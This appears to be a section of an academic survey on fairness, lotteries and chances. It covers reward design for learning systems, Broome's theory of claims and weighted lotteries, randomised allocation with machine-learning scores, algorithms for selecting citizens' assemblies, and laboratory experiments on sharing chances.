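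Skalse and Abate give another reason to care about more than the optimal policy. For any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some Markov reward makes it optimal. But training rarely finds the best policy for a complicated task, so the reward should also rank the imperfect ones correctly. With the weights above, a system that starts by giving A the good 90% of the time cannot increase its expected reward by changing.

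A training method that recalculated the weights whenever expected returns changed would be maximising W(E[u]) itself, with a reward that depends on the current policy. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, add that this objective is hard to optimise, because sampled episodes don't directly give an unbiased estimate of which way to adjust the policy. For example, if each estimate uses one episode, applying W to that episode's returns gives E[W(u)] on average, which is the ex post objective, rather than W(E[u]).

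### Scoring two runs together

The proof against ex ante fairness assumes that the designer scores one run at a time. To get varied answers from a system, GX-Chen and colleagues sample several answers at once and score the set against several reward functions, counting only the best answer for each function. For A and B, this would mean running the policy twice and scoring, for each person, whether at least one run gave them the good. If A gets it with probability p in each run, the average score is ½ + p(1 − p). This is highest only at p = ½, the fair coin, which scores 0.75, while "always A" scores 0.5.

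The same idea works for the product of expected utilities. Because the runs are independent, multiplying A's utility from the first run by B's from the second gives E[u₁]E[u₂] on average. Epstein and Segal's quadratic formula consists of such products and simple sums, so a designer can estimate all of it from pairs of runs.

The system must not know which run it is in. Otherwise it could give the good to A in the first run and to B in the second, and the designer would be giving a perfect score of 1 for taking turns. The score also applies to the pair of runs, so there is still no value for a single episode that can favour the coin.

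### Putting the draw on record

John Broome tries to reconcile the coin toss with expected utility by counting the draw as part of the outcome. For B, losing a fair draw is different from being passed over, even though A gets the good in both cases. If being passed over is a harm, it should lower the value of the outcome.

A reward can favor a fair lottery when the draw is an event in the environment. Suppose the system can give the good to A, give it to B, or press a button that starts an official lottery. It earns 1 for handing over the good and an extra 0.1 if the lottery chose the recipient, so pressing the button scores 1.1 and "always A" scores 1. This doesn't contradict the proof, because "always press the button" isn't a mixture of "always A" and "always B", neither of which ever produces the episode "A won the lottery".

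The bonus also gives fairness a fixed weight, which a large enough difference in benefit can outweigh. If the good is worth 1 to A and b to B, the lottery scores (1 + b)/2 + 0.1, which is more than the 1 for giving the good directly to A only if b is above 0.8. The bonus must also be worded carefully. If b is 0.99, honouring the first draw scores 1.095 on average, but a system that keeps drawing until A wins scores 1.1. To prevent this, the designer has to record every draw and give the bonus only if the good went to the first winner.

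Many learning systems randomise differently, by sampling an action from their own probabilities. An episode then contains the action but not the probabilities. "A got the good" looks the same whether A's chance was 50%, 99% or 100%, so f has to give it the same value. Recording the random number wouldn't help. If the number is 0.3, A gets the good whether the rule gave A every number below 0.5 or every number below 0.99.

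A designer could have the system output a probability and let the environment make the random draw. That probability is then an action, so the reward can depend on it. For a single decision between two people, A and B, the designer could set the reward to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of choosing A. This reward is highest when p is 0.5. The approach becomes unwieldy in longer tasks because each person's expected return depends on everything the system will do later, so the system would have to output a complete plan. The system might also output "A for certain" half the time and "B for certain" the other half, in which case both people would have an even chance but the reward would be 0 every time.

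The reward can also depend directly on the system's action probabilities. *Regularised* reinforcement learning subtracts a penalty, αF[π(s)], that depends on the probabilities π(s) of the available actions in state s. A common version adds a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread. With α = 0.1, the fair coin scores about 1.07 and "always A" scores 1.

The system receives this bonus at each step, but the bonus isn't a function of the episode, so the objective belongs to the third level. The bonus is also a crude measure of fairness, because it rewards any randomness. GX-Chen and colleagues observe that the best policy under an entropy bonus gives every action some probability, including very bad ones. If the system could also destroy the good, the best policy with α = 0.5 would do so about 6% of the time.

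### Options that could never exist

Critics object that Broome's proposal conflicts with the theory it is meant to rescue. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires a ranking of every lottery over the outcomes, including those that make one outcome certain. If "A wins a fair draw" is an outcome, the ranking has to include an option in which A is certain to win a fair draw, but a draw that A is certain to win isn't fair. The ranking also has to include a 90% chance of "A wins a fifty-fifty draw", which is equally impossible.

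These options matter because the theory uses such mixtures to measure an outcome's utility. It compares getting the outcome for certain with a gamble between a better one and a worse one. If nobody can make sense of the certain option, that comparison has no clear meaning.

One reply is that people can rank things that could never happen. That seems plausible for some impossible options, but less so for one with a self-contradictory description. A better reply is that engineers don't need to derive the numbers from a ranking of all lotteries. They can set the lottery bonus at 0.1 and apply it to the episodes that occur.

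The objection then affects the justification more than the reward. Bowling and colleagues also assume a ranking of every distribution over histories. Their theorem therefore shows that someone who values fair draws is committed to maximising an expected value only if that person can also rank the impossible distributions. A log that says "the official coin landed heads" is possible in any episode, but if it appeared in every episode, we would stop believing that the coin was fair, because each log records one toss and the coin's fairness depends on what happens across many episodes.

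### Utility that depends on chances

Richard Bradley and H. Orri Stefánsson put chances into the theory explicitly, an approach they call *chance-sensitive utility*. People can then value "A has a 50% chance of the good" in its own right, just as they value "A has the good".

In *How Valuable are Chances?* (2015), Stefánsson and Bradley examine what they call Chance Neutrality, the principle that once we know whether something happened, it shouldn't matter to us how likely it was. Someone who prefers "B lost after a fair draw" to "B was passed over" rejects this principle. In *Fair Chance and Modal Consequentialism* (2015), Stefánsson defends the related view that the value of what happened often depends on what could have happened.

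To see what Chance Neutrality does, let a lottery P give outcome zⱼ the probability pⱼ. Chance-sensitive utility values the lottery at

V(P) = Σⱼ pⱼ V(zⱼ and P).

The *Principal Principle* requires people who know the chance of something to expect it to that degree, so the weights are the probabilities. If Chance Neutrality also holds, knowing P makes no difference to the value of zⱼ, so V(zⱼ and P) is just V(zⱼ). The formula becomes V(P) = Σⱼ pⱼV(zⱼ), which is ordinary expected utility. Stefánsson and Bradley accept the Principal Principle but argue that rationality doesn't require people to value lotteries in this linear way, and therefore doesn't require Chance Neutrality.

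In *Ellsberg's Paradox and the value of chances*, Bradley (2016) suggests that chances may have diminishing marginal utility, as money does. Going from no chance to a 50% chance is then worth more than going from a 50% chance to certainty. If a 50% chance of the good is worth 0.6 to each person, the coin toss is worth 1.2 in total, compared with 1 for "always A".

The Ellsberg paradox, in which people prefer known odds to unknown ones, gives some evidence for this. Suppose you win a prize for drawing a red ball. One urn is half red and half black, and the other is equally likely to be all red or all black. The first urn gives you a chance worth 0.6. The second gives you a chance of either 1 or 0, worth 0.5 on average. You should therefore choose the first urn, as many people do in similar experiments.

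The same reasoning applies to Henning's rescuer, since a name written down in advance is like the second urn. On this theory you would pay a little for the lottery, so Henning must already assume something close to Chance Neutrality to claim that you wouldn't. But people who dislike unknown odds may simply distrust whoever filled the urn, so the paradox is weak evidence that a chance is good for someone who loses.

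The formula for V(P) averages the values of the outcomes, but the value of each outcome can change when the lottery changes. Without further restrictions, any function F that assigns values to distributions fits the formula, because a designer can set V(zⱼ and P) equal to F(P) for every outcome, which makes the average F(P) too. A theory that values chances directly therefore doesn't drop to the second level just because its values can be called expected values.

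For a learning system, the source of the chances matters. If an official draw with published odds decides which of two patients gets a kidney, the odds are part of the episode, and V(zⱼ and P) is an ordinary episode value that a designer can use as the reward. If the system's own action probabilities decide, the episode records only who got the kidney. An auditor could estimate the odds by running the system a thousand times on the same two patients, but not from a single run.

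## Claims, equal chances and weighted lotteries for scarce goods

Suppose the auditor finds that the system gives one patient the kidney in about 600 of the thousand runs and gives it to the other in about 400. Whether those odds are fair depends on more than how much each patient would gain. It may also matter who has waited longer, or what the hospital promised each of them. John Broome, who wants to count a fair draw as part of the outcome, also has a theory of what makes a draw fair. He gives an early statement of it in *Selecting people randomly* (1984), where he argues that a utilitarian approach to the question is inadequate.

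### Reasons owed to the person

A surgeon might give a kidney to a particular patient because she needs it and has waited as long as anyone, or because her research will save other people. A *claim* is a reason owed to the patient herself. Her need can be a claim, but the value of her research to strangers isn't one, even if it is a good reason to save her. Piller adds in *Treating Broome Fairly* that not every need creates a claim. Someone who needs an onion for dinner may have a claim on a neighbour she has helped before, but not on everybody who owns an onion.

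Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. Two people with equal claims to some grain should each get half. The requirement is purely comparative, so a distributor who gives neither of them anything is also perfectly fair. But claims also create a separate demand that somebody meet them. Broome places this demand outside fairness and holds that it sometimes outweighs fairness, so he doesn't conclude that surgeons should throw kidneys away.

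A kidney can't be shared, so giving it to one of two patients with equal claims leaves the other's claim unmet. A lottery still treats the patients equally in one respect, because it gives them the same chance. Broome calls this chance a "surrogate satisfaction", which Henning takes to mean a lesser substitute for the kidney. Henning's example of a person who loses the draw and dies would then count against the theory. Piller replies that the lottery partly satisfies the requirement of equal treatment, not the loser's claim, so the theory doesn't imply that the draw left the loser better off.

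When claims are equal, withholding the good from everyone is fairest, holding a lottery is second, and giving the good to one person without a lottery is least fair. Whether the benefit of using the good justifies the loss of fairness is a separate question. With a kidney, it clearly does. Piller gives an example where it does not, in which two children would each rather stay at home than see the other win the choice of a Sunday outing.

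### Claims of strength 3 and 2

Now suppose A's claim to an indivisible good has strength 3 and B's has strength 2.

| Rule | A's chance | B's chance | Average strength of the claim met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger claim wins | 100% | 0% | 3 |
| Equal chances | 50% | 50% | 2.5 |
| Weighted lottery | 60% | 40% | 2.6 |

A system whose reward equals the strength of the claim it meets will always choose A. Giving both equal chances disregards the difference between the claims. Broome's weighted lottery gives A a greater chance because its claim is stronger, but still gives B some chance. Maximizing a welfare function of people's chances can produce this lottery. If A's chance is p, then p³(1 − p)² is highest at p = 0.6. Maximizing this product is equivalent to maximizing the geometric mean of the two chances, weighted by the claims. It divides chances the same way Moulin's radio manager divided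 airtime among the stations' fans.

The philosopher Brad Hooker finds weighted lotteries highly implausible when one claim is much stronger than the other. If you need a medicine to save your life and I need it to save my little finger, he sees nothing unfair in giving it to you, and no reason to give me even a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning it. Piller agrees about such cases, but prefers an example where both people want the same benefit. Two colleagues finish a job early and one may go home. If one of them did nine tenths of the work, it seems unfair to let the other go home because of a draw. If they contributed almost equally, a draw seems better than simply choosing whoever did slightly more.

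Piller argues that Broome's theory allows both judgements, because a weighted lottery is fair as a procedure but risks an unfair result. He leaves it to judgement which matters more in a given case. Some arithmetic shows why the answer might change. Suppose two claims have strengths a and b that add up to 100, with a the larger, and the unfairness of a result is measured by the strength of the unmet claim. If the stronger claim always wins, the unfairness is b. A weighted lottery increases the average unfairness by b(a − b)/100.

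| Strengths | Chance B loses if the stronger claim wins | Extra unfairness the lottery risks |
|---|---|---|
| 51 and 49 | 49 points | 0.98 |
| 60 and 40 | 40 points | 8 |
| 90 and 10 | 10 points | 8 |

The expected extra unfairness of a lottery is the same at 60 to 40 as at 90 to 10, but giving the good directly to A would take four times as much chance from B in the first case. If each percentage point of lost chance counts as half a unit of unfairness, the lottery is fairer as long as A's claim is less than three times as strong as B's. On that assumption, a lottery should decide between claims of 3 and 2.

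### Measuring a claim

James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood object to weighted lotteries because they think there is no accurate way to set the weights, and fairness can't require the impossible. *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (Sharadin, 2016) sets out their cases. Without a medicine, Ann will die, Bryant will lose a finger and Charles will lose an arm. Charles should get a better chance against Ann than Bryant would, but Kirkpatrick and Eastwood think nobody can accurately tell how much better.

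Sharadin answers that the objection would also apply to goods that can be divided, where hardly anyone doubts that a stronger claim deserves a larger share. He adds that a lottery needs only the ratio between the strengths of two claims. If Ann and Amy will both die without the medicine, each should have a 50% chance of getting it, however strong a claim to life is. In harder cases, people may have to use rough rules, as they do when they can't state exactly how confident they are in a belief. The difficulty of following a standard precisely doesn't show that the standard is wrong.

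That is a good defence of the theory, but it doesn't give an engineer any weights to use. Piller suggests that someone who can only say that an arm's claim against a finger deserves a chance between 75% and 98% could draw a number from that range and then hold a lottery with it, though he doesn't favour a lottery in that case. If every number in the range is equally likely, the two draws together give the arm an 86.5% chance, the same as a single lottery using the midpoint.

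Rough measurement is a reason to prefer the weighted lottery when claims are close. Suppose the true strengths of A's and B's claims are 51 and 49, and either estimate may be off by up to 2. The weighted lottery then gives B a chance of between 47% and 51%. If the stronger claim always wins, the same errors can change B's chance from 0% to 100%.

### Results first

Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, accepts that entering a claim in a lottery contributes to fairness, but denies that this contribution can outweigh fairness in the result. On this view, we should compare options first by how fair their results are, and consider chances only when the results are equally fair. Two people with exactly equal claims to a good should toss a coin for it, but if one person's claim is even slightly stronger, that person should get the good.

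Lazenby's view explains why past chances matter. If one person has already had a chance and lost, that can be a reason to give the next chance to someone else. He argues that philosophers who think lotteries merely express respect for people's equal status can't easily explain this, because on their view the loser hasn't received anything.

The difficulty is that B's chance falls from a half to zero once B's claim is even slightly weaker, though nobody may be able to measure the difference. Broome argues that if fairness is important, tiny differences between claims shouldn't outweigh the fairness of a draw. Piller finds this persuasive but admits that it assumes a draw between slightly unequal claims is fair at all, which Hooker denies. Lazenby could deny it too, but this would help him less because he already grants that a chance counts for something.

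### Whether fairness requires giving anything

Ben Saunders, Hooker and others think fairness also requires that people actually get what they have claims to. Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, illustrate the dispute with Romeo, who owes $20 to Abram and $60 to Benvolio but has only $40. He could pay them $10 and $30, or pay them $5 and $15 and keep the rest. Both divisions are proportional, so they are equally fair under Broome's principle.

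In reply to Hooker's version of the objection, Piller imagines marking student essays by throwing dice. All the students are treated the same, and all have a complaint, which Piller thinks is that he has been unjust or disrespectful, not unfair. If he marks one essay properly and gives it a poor mark, while still throwing dice for the rest, that student can complain that the others got a chance of a lucky throw. This complaint depends entirely on a comparison, so Piller concludes that we need a purely comparative idea, whatever we call it.

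Both sides agree that Romeo should hand over all $40, so much of their dispute is about the word "fair". But a formal objective must state the requirement to meet claims rather than leave it to common sense, because destroying every kidney would be perfectly fair in the comparative sense. Wintein and Heilmann therefore include both demands in fairness, and give meeting claims as fully as possible priority over meeting them in proportion.

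The priority given to fairness matters most when the groups differ in size. Broome (1998) writes in *Kamm on fairness* that if a rescuer can save either five people or one, tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but the rescuer should save the five anyway because the greater good overrides fairness. Others would hold a weighted lottery that gives the five a five-in-six chance. On average, the coin toss saves 3 people, the weighted lottery saves about 4.3, and simply choosing the five saves 5.

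Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka (2024), in *Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries*, show that such lotteries can greatly reduce the expected number of people saved. Suppose a rescuer can save either one group of 500 people or any one of 500 separate pairs. If everyone's claim has the same influence on the draw, the large group has a one-in-three chance. The lottery then saves 168 people on average, although the rescuer could save 500 for certain.

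A larger group also doesn't always get a better chance than a smaller one. Suppose four people belong to overlapping groups of three, each of which leaves out one of them, while two other people form a pair. Giving all six people equal influence gives the pair a one-in-three chance and each group of three a one-in-six chance. Tank and colleagues propose instead scoring lotteries by the expected number of people saved as a share of the largest number possible. The lottery with the 500 pairs scores about 0.34, which is low enough to make Broome's willingness to let the greater good override fairness look sensible.

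### When software ranks the candidates

Employers, hospitals and welfare offices increasingly use software to score people and give the available places to those with the highest scores. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, apply Broome's theory to this practice. They argue that people with stronger claims should have better chances, and that everyone with a claim should have some chance. A simple cut-off meets neither requirement, because everyone below it has zero chance, however strong their claim.

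Their basic method draws one winner at a time, giving each remaining claimant a chance proportional to the strength of their claim. Suppose there are two places, and A, B and C have claims of strength 3, 2 and 1. A has a one-in-two chance in the first draw, and another chance in the second if someone else wins the first. Over both draws, A, B and C have chances of 85%, about 73% and about 42%. Strict proportionality would give them 100%, 67% and 33%, so drawing one winner at a time somewhat favours the weaker claims.

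Jain and colleagues also argue that a cut-off does more harm when many organisations use the same model. For example, suppose four employers each interview 25 of the same 100 applicants, who all have about equally strong claims. If the employers use the same ranking, 25 people get four interviews each and 75 get none. If each employer holds its own lottery, there are still 100 interviews, but each applicant has a 0.75⁴ chance of getting none, so only about 32 people miss out.

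The draws have to be separate. If a vendor held one lottery and sent all four employers the same list, 75 people would again get no interview. Employers who coordinated could interview everybody once, which is better than any lottery can do. Randomising is therefore most useful where organisations share a model but don't coordinate. The same people can also lose repeatedly over time, for example if being refused medical care worsens the health record used in the next decision.

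Lotteries usually select some people who would benefit less than some of those turned away. Jain and colleagues reduce this loss by giving half the places to the people with the highest scores and drawing lots for the rest among people near the cut-off. In simulations with normally distributed claims and places for a quarter of the people, this lowered expected benefit by about 2%. When there were more than two decision-makers, the share of people rejected by all of them fell by more than 20%.

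They also tested the idea on Swiss records from 2003, treating help with finding work as the scarce good and the risk of staying unemployed for at least a year as the claim. Among people who had received no assistance, 44% stayed unemployed that long. Among the quarter with the highest predicted risk, the figure was 63.3%, averaged over three kinds of model. Drawing lots for half the places lowered it by 0.8 percentage points.

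Another version holds a lottery for people on whom the models disagree. Jain and colleagues trained eleven models on different samples of the data and gave places outright to people whom all eleven selected. People selected by only some of the models entered a lottery, weighted by how many models had selected them. With random forests, one type of model, the lottery decided 32% of the places and led to a loss of 0.2 points. Drawing lots for the same number of places near the cut-off led to a loss of 0.6 points.

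If the scores are the best estimates available, choosing the highest scores maximises expected benefit, even when the predictions are very uncertain. Uncertainty makes the expected loss from using a lottery small, but doesn't eliminate it. An exception is that a decision-maker who sees results only for the people it selects can learn from selecting others. Jain and colleagues go too far when they suggest that, because predictions are so uncertain, there may sometimes be no real trade-off. The case for the lottery still has to rest on what the organisation owes to the people it might turn away.

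### Objections and later work

Jain and colleagues argue that organisations need deliberate lotteries even though human judgement is inconsistent, because its errors don't fall on people at random and often fall most heavily on marginalised groups. They exclude criminal trials, where a defendant isn't competing with others for a scarce good and the court has to judge each case on its own.

Vredenburgh (2025), in *Fairness and randomness in decision-making*, defends lotteries against the view that they should only break exact ties, and against the view that they are no better than other arbitrary ways of choosing. Her new argument concerns criteria that are both arbitrary and highly standardised. If every employer used software that marked applicants down for their typeface, an applicant could be shut out of every job, whereas a single manager with the same dislike would deny her only one.

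Fair allocation can also sacrifice a lot of benefit, depending on how one defines fairness. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) compares it with allocation chosen purely for benefit and finds that the loss has no upper limit under some definitions but is bounded under an adapted form of proportional fairness. The small losses in the Swiss data therefore don't show that every fairness requirement leads to only a small loss. Work on lottery design continues in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), which deals with peer review and grant funding, and in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026).

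Castro points out in *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?* that equal error rates between groups don't give individuals equal chances. Suppose a system wrongly flags 20% of the innocent people in each of two groups. If the system is deterministic, it always gives the same answer for the same inputs, so each innocent person's chance of a false flag was either 0 or 1, not 20%.

Castro suggests asking what would have happened if some irrelevant fact had been different. A kidney draw isn't rigged in favour of the staff's friends if no loser would have won by being a friend. A computer's draw can pass this test even if its starting number fixed the winner in advance. But if this is the only test, a cut-off that ignores irrelevant facts also passes, even when it separates two people with nearly equal claims.

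### Similar odds for similar people

A condition that does rule out such cut-offs comes from *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues. They describe a decision rule as giving each person x a lottery M(x) over outcomes, and call the rule *individually fair* if, for every two people x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Here d measures how much the two people differ in ways that matter for the decision, and D measures how much their lotteries differ. When each person either gets a good or doesn't, D can be the gap between the two people's chances of getting it.

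If two people have claims of 51 and 49, and d is 0.02, a rule that always favors the stronger claim fails the condition because their chances differ by 1. A lottery with chances of 51% and 49% passes, as do tossing a fair coin and refusing both people. The condition limits how differently a system may treat similar people, but doesn't require it to give the stronger claim any advantage or to give anyone the good. Broome's principle adds the first requirement, and his separate demand that claims be met adds the second.

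The condition also shows a weakness in drawing lots only near the cut-off. In the version that Jain and colleagues tested, people just above the lottery band are certain to get a place, those in the band have about an even chance, and those just below it have none. This replaces one big jump in people's chances with two smaller ones. To remove them, the designer has to raise people's chances gradually as their scores rise. Someone still has to choose d, which means deciding how much a difference in need or merit should matter.

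### Choosing a citizens' assembly

Citizens' assemblies, which bring together members of the public to discuss a policy, already select their members through lotteries that an algorithm designs for fairness. Irish assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion led to changes in the constitution. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Organisers invite a large random sample of people, and those who are willing form a pool. An algorithm then draws a panel from this pool to meet quotas for characteristics such as sex, age and education.

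The quotas often make equal chances impossible. Suppose 80 of 100 volunteers have a degree and 20 don't, and a panel of ten needs five of each. Volunteers without a degree then have an average chance of 25%, and graduates 6.25%. Without quotas, everyone would have a 10% chance. With several quotas, an algorithm that simply fills places can leave people with unusual combinations of characteristics almost no chance.

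*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, by Bailey Flanigan and colleagues, presents LEXIMIN, an algorithm that chooses a lottery over panels that all meet the quotas. It makes the lowest individual chance of selection as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. This assesses welfare by people's expected utilities, treating each person's chance of selection as her expected utility. The quotas constrain the actual result, whichever panel is drawn.

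Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with an earlier algorithm, LEGACY, on data from ten assemblies in Europe and North America, with panels of 20 to 170 members. In nine cases, LEGACY gave some volunteers a chance of selection close to zero. With LEXIMIN, the least likely volunteer's chance was between 26% and 65% of what everyone would have had without quotas, with a median of 49%. If 200 people volunteer for 40 places, that median gives the least likely volunteer a chance of about 10%, instead of 20%.

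Organisers now widely use algorithms of this type, but giving everyone an equal chance doesn't determine which people serve together. Suppose organisers need to choose a panel of two from four volunteers. They could toss a coin to choose either volunteers 1 and 2 or volunteers 3 and 4, or they could draw one of the six possible pairs at random. Both methods give everyone a 50% chance, but with the coin toss, volunteers 1 and 3 can never serve together. De Azevedo and Gölz report that the existing algorithms often choose among only a few panels, which can likewise tie some volunteers' selection to that of others.

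Their own algorithm, MAXENTROPY, makes every panel that meets the quotas equally likely. It handled 78 of 86 real selection problems, and they are making it available on a website for organisers. It equalises individual chances less well than algorithms designed to do that. A second version first fixes each volunteer's chance, then makes the draw as random as those chances and the quotas allow.

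## What people choose when chances and results conflict

Diamond's argument for the coin toss depends on a judgement he expected others to share. Economists have since tested whether people act on that judgement, usually by having them divide money or lottery tickets in a laboratory.

### Tickets for two families

Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020), in *When Fair Isn’t Fair*, had students in San Diego help decide which of two poor Kenyan families would receive $10. The draw used 20 tickets. A computer had already divided 10 of them, for example giving 2 to family A and 8 to family B, and the student divided the other 10. Students saw photographs of the possible recipients but couldn't tell which family was A and which was B. Across the various versions of the experiment, 702 people took part.

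In one group of 71 students, 67% of the divisions made before the draw exactly offset the computer's. In the example, that means giving 8 tickets to A and 2 to B, so that each family holds 10.

As with Diamond's coin, every division has the same expected sum and, if W treats the families alike, the same expected welfare, so the students might have chosen at random among options they thought equal. To test this, Andreoni and colleagues offered another 72 students a larger prize if they moved all their own tickets to the family they had given fewer. In the example, B would then hold 18 of the 20 tickets. Students refused an extra 10 cents in 75% of cases and an extra $5 in 47%.

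With the Gini function (3x₁ + x₂)/4, and dollars as utilities, the offer of an extra $5 looks like this:

| Option | Expected dollars (A, B) | E[Σu] | W(E[u]) | E[W(u)] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tickets each, $10 prize | (5, 5) | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 2 and 18 tickets, $15 prize | (1.50, 13.50) | 15 | 4.5 | 3.75 |

Only the welfare of expectations favours refusing. Andreoni and colleagues acknowledge a rival explanation. Someone who cares only about results would also split the tickets evenly if they treated a 50% chance as worth more than half of a certainty. A further experiment, in which students divided the prize itself, suggested that both kinds of people may exist.

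### When the giver can lose

These students could choose equal chances without giving up anything themselves. *‘Give me a chance!’ An experiment in social decision under risk* (Krawczyk and Le Lec, 2010) tested people who had to give up some of their own chances. The 128 participants, mostly students in Amsterdam, played versions of the *dictator game*, in which one player divides something and the other has no say.

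Each dictator had ten tokens to divide. In the versions with equal prizes, a token was worth €2 in cash, a 10% chance of winning a single €20 prize, or a 10% chance of winning the holder's own €20 prize in a separate draw. With separate draws, both players could win, or neither. About half the dictators behaved completely selfishly. The other results come mainly from the 35 who gave something when tokens were cash. On average, they gave 2.43 tokens as cash, 1.98 with separate draws and 1.34 with a single prize.

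Expected welfare can't explain the last figure. With a single prize there are only two possible results, so a dictator who even slightly prefers winning should keep every token. The welfare of expectations can't explain why gifts were larger with separate draws, because a token transfers the same expected amount in both lotteries. A concern for results can explain the difference, because giving away half the tokens makes the results equal half the time with separate draws and never with a single prize.

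When prizes are equal, the expected sum is the same however dictators divide the tokens, so it explains none of these differences. It had some influence when prizes were unequal, with dictators giving about half a token less for each €10 that moved from the other player's prize to their own.

On average, the generous dictators behaved as if they were combining an ex ante and an ex post criterion, though that average could also come from different people following different criteria. When Krawczyk and Le Lec sorted these 35 dictators individually, 32% fitted only the ex ante view, 15% only the ex post view, 25% either view and 28% neither. Some may also have given a token to look generous, whatever it was worth.

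Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2012), in *Dictating the Risk*, ran a similar experiment with 76 pairs of students in Maryland. Each dictator divided 100 tokens in several tasks. On average, each token given away cost the dictator 10 cents and brought the recipient 10 cents.

| What the tokens bought | Average gift | Dictators who gave nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for both | 21.1 | 50% |
| Cash for the dictator, chances of $10 for the recipient | 15.6 | 49% |
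| Cash for the dictator, chances of $5 for the recipient | 15.4 | 39% |
| Chances of a single $10 prize | 18.2 | 57% |
| Chances of separate $10 prizes | 16.3 | 54% |

Here too, many dictators (43%) gave away chances of a single prize, which counts against expected welfare. But this time, gifts were no larger with separate prizes. Recipients had expected a difference, with 58% predicting that they would get nothing with a single prize, compared with only 38% with separate prizes.

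Brock and colleagues still concluded that dictators care about results as well as chances, because they gave less when tokens bought the recipient a chance instead of cash. Krawczyk and Le Lec disputed this in a 2016 comment, which Le Lec's *Essais en économie expérimentale et comportementale* (2019) reprints along with their own experiment. A dictator who dislikes risk may see a 1% chance of $10 as worth less than 10 cents. She would then have a reason to give less even if she cared only about prospects, because her gifts would do less good. Brock and colleagues didn't measure attitudes to risk, so they can't rule this out. Recipients in their Maryland experiment also learned only their final payment, so a mean dictator could let them blame bad luck, whereas recipients in Krawczyk and Le Lec's Amsterdam experiment learned what the dictator had decided.

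Either explanation could account for the smaller gifts. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that some people share chances even when equal results are impossible. The evidence that the same people also care about results is weaker, because it depends mostly on a difference of about two thirds of a token among 35 dictators.

In another task, the Maryland dictators could change only who bore the risk. Each player's expected payoff was $5 whatever the dictator chose. At one extreme, the dictator got $5 for certain while the recipient faced a coin toss between nothing and $10. In the middle, each faced a toss between $2.50 and $7.50, and 22% of dictators chose exactly this option. Those who had given more cash tended to choose closer to the middle. A designer who compared only expected dollars would miss this kind of fairness, although expected utilities can reflect it if people dislike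 risk.

### Living with the result

A person who prefers a fair draw may feel differently after losing it. Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2006), in *Fair procedures. Evidence from games involving lotteries*, studied how people respond to proposals that they can accept or reject. In the first game, both players gain from agreeing, but each prefers a different agreement. When one player could propose an unbiased lottery, the other accepted or rejected it in much the same pattern as an equal split. This fits the welfare of expectations, which ranks the lottery and the equal split equally if nothing is wasted, whereas expected welfare ranks the equal split higher.

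In the second game, a random draw chose the offer. Players accepted an offer that favoured one side more readily if the draw had been unbiased. By the time they answered, the draw was over and the money on offer was the same either way. All three objectives give the same value to an offer whether the draw was biased or unbiased, if they count only what can still happen. The players seem to have agreed with Machina's mother, who told the losing child that it had already had a chance.

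Other people want to make the results less unequal. In *Just Luck* (Cappelen, Konow and colleagues, 2013), experiment participants took risks and then distributed the money. Many considered only the opportunities everyone had at the start, but most favoured some redistribution afterwards. Impartial spectators held views similar to those of the people whose money was at stake.

Redistribution can improve both expected welfare and the welfare of expectations, so choosing it isn't clear evidence that people favor the first. Suppose two people each toss a coin for $100. If they agree to pool their winnings and split them equally, each still expects $50 on average but is less likely to end up with nothing. If both dislike risk, pooling improves their prospects, and they would agree to it before the toss.

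Many participants also treated inequalities due to luck differently from inequalities due to choice. All three objectives don't capture this distinction if they use only utilities, because someone who gambled away $50 and someone who lost $50 in an accident may be equally badly off. A designer who thinks the second person has a stronger claim to help has to record how each loss happened.

### Changing the division after the draw

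Andreoni and colleagues also gave students an unexpected chance to change their minds. After dividing their tickets, the students learned whether one of their own ten had won, but not which one. If one had, they could divide the ten again. The group of 71 students changed 68% of these divisions, most often to five tickets each.

Across four groups, students switched from equal overall chances to an equal split of their own tickets in 44% of cases. They chose equal overall chances and kept to that choice in only 17%. The pattern was about as common among students who had already made decisions from both points of view.

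Suppose the computer gives all its tickets to A, so the student gives all of hers to B. If she switches to giving A and B five tickets each whenever one of hers wins, A's overall chance rises from 50% to 75%. The same would happen if a coin were tossed again only when B won. Under the Gini function, the switch lowers the welfare of expectations from 5 to 3.75.

Andreoni and colleagues call the second division "ex post fair", but one family still gets the whole $10 and the other gets nothing. The students were evening out the remaining chances, not the results. Their choices fit the welfare of expectations only if one recalculates it after each piece of news, rather than applying it to the whole plan. Critics of Diamond's coin predicted similar behaviour.

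If the students saw their second choice as a lapse, they should have wanted to prevent it. Andreoni and colleagues let 72 students revise several divisions, then asked whether they wanted to give up the option of later revisions. They gave it up 41% of the time, insisted on keeping it 30% of the time, and otherwise didn't mind. But the students who gave it up most often had never revised anything, and may just have wanted to avoid answering twice. Those who had twice switched from equal overall chances to five tickets each gave it up only 17% of the time and insisted on keeping it more than half the time.

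Another 46 students wrote instructions in advance for what to do if one of their tickets won. The original division had already settled this by assigning every ticket to a family, but 57% of the instructions gave each family five tickets, and only 16% kept the families' overall chances equal. When asked to explain their revisions, several students wrote that they had used the same reasoning as before, and none mentioned a conflict.

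Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common approach to fairness is a simple rule of treating equally deserving people equally in whatever decision is at hand. They suggest that a society of such people would set up policies to give everyone equal opportunities, then agree to undermine those policies once it knew who had lost. For example, a government may offer everyone the chance to buy disaster insurance and later compensate those who didn't buy it, which gives people less reason to buy it next time.

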